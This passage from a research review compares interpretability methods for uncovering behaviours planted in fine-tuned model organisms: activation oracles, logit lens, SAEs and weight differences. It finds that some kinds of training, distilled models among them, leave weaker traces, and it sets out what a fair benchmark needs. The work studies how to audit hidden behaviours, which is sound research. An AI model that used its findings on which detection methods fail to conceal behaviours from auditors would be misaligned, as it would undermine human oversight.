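|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| All distilled from trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distilled from teachers trained on example answers | 28.9% |
| Distilled from teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from teachers trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms are easier to interpret than distilled models partly because the ordinary ones are trained on data with an unnatural style. A distilled model learns from another model's normal answers, so it doesn't pick up that style.

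Dilution may explain the results for integrated training, but the evidence is mixed. The ADL study found that mixing in ordinary text weakened the trace, and integrated training has roughly 40 to 80 ordinary examples for each altered one, depending on the behaviour. However, in eight comparisons of OLMo models, adding an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two cases, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The much higher ratios in integrated training might have a larger effect.

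There may also be a simpler reason. The researchers subtracted the activations of the model that training started from. For the integrated OLMo models, that model had not yet had preference training, so the difference presumably also contained everything else that preference training changed.

Subtracting an earlier model generally helped. Wherever the oracles and the logit lens gave results above the noise, they worked better on differences than on the fine-tuned model alone.

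### Why the SAE results stayed out of the main comparison

Szablewski and colleagues also tested an SAE with 16,384 latents on twelve of the Gemma models. They encoded the activations of both models and ranked the latents by how much their strength had increased. A language model then judged which of the top latents had labels related to the behaviour.

To measure how many relevant labels would turn up by chance, they applied the submarine judge to the Italian food models and the Italian food judge to the submarine models. On general prompts, only one of the twelve models scored above the noise threshold, with 6.2% relevant latents against a threshold of 5.7%. The highest score for an Italian food model was 7.0%, below the 7.5% threshold for that behaviour.

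The SAE encoded only whole states, so the mismatch between its biases and a difference can't explain the weak results. They may instead have arisen because the behaviour barely affects activations on unrelated prompts, the dictionary lacks suitable latents, or the labels are poor. All five submarine models cleared the threshold on prompts about military topics that didn't mention submarines, but an investigator would have to know the topic already to choose such prompts. The test covered one SAE at one layer of a small model, and each threshold rests on only seven scores, so the results don't show that SAEs fail in general.

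### What a benchmark needs

Comparing methods across kinds of training first requires models that show the behaviour equally often. Otherwise a method may seem to work better on one kind of training only because that training produced a stronger behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes also checking that a model organism keeps its general abilities, and that its writing and activations on general prompts contain no obvious and unrealistic signs of the special training. Several of the earlier studies it reviews reported only how often the target behaviour occurred.

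Each model also needs a control, ideally one that nobody can tell apart from it by asking questions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested ten ways of provoking hidden behaviours in a set of ten models that included controls, sampling 100 answers from each model with each one. The behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in the model organisms and their controls. If an internal method can separate such a pair, it has found something that these behavioural tests missed.

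A realistic test includes models trained by several methods to show the same behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues recommend adding distilled models, which take few resources to make, and integrated models where the original training data are public. They also warn against drawing conclusions from a single model. Their own models are small and have harmless behaviours, so the results may not hold for deception in a large model.

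Finally, the score shouldn't depend on a target word known in advance. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' comparison, ADL with the J++-lens ranked "whale" second for the model with the string trigger, which is a near-perfect score. But the top ten also included "houston", "atlanta", "washington", "exxon" and "shell", so someone who didn't know the target might well conclude that the model had learned about American cities or the oil industry. The weight readout for the same model was much clearer, because "whale" came first and the other nine were short function words and single letters.

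In a better test, an investigator, human or AI, who doesn't know the behaviour guesses it from the readout, and someone else grades the guess. Szablewski and colleagues did this for oracles and steering, but not for the lenses or the SAE. They also graded guesses about one behaviour as if they were about another, to see how often a guess is right by accident. This false-positive rate for the oracles reached 6.4% at one layer, almost entirely because of a single prompt about intelligent machines.

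No comparison yet covers all the main tools. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test any SAEs or models that describe activations, and Szablewski and colleagues didn't test weight differences or Diff Mining. Neither group tested crosscoders or diff-SAEs.
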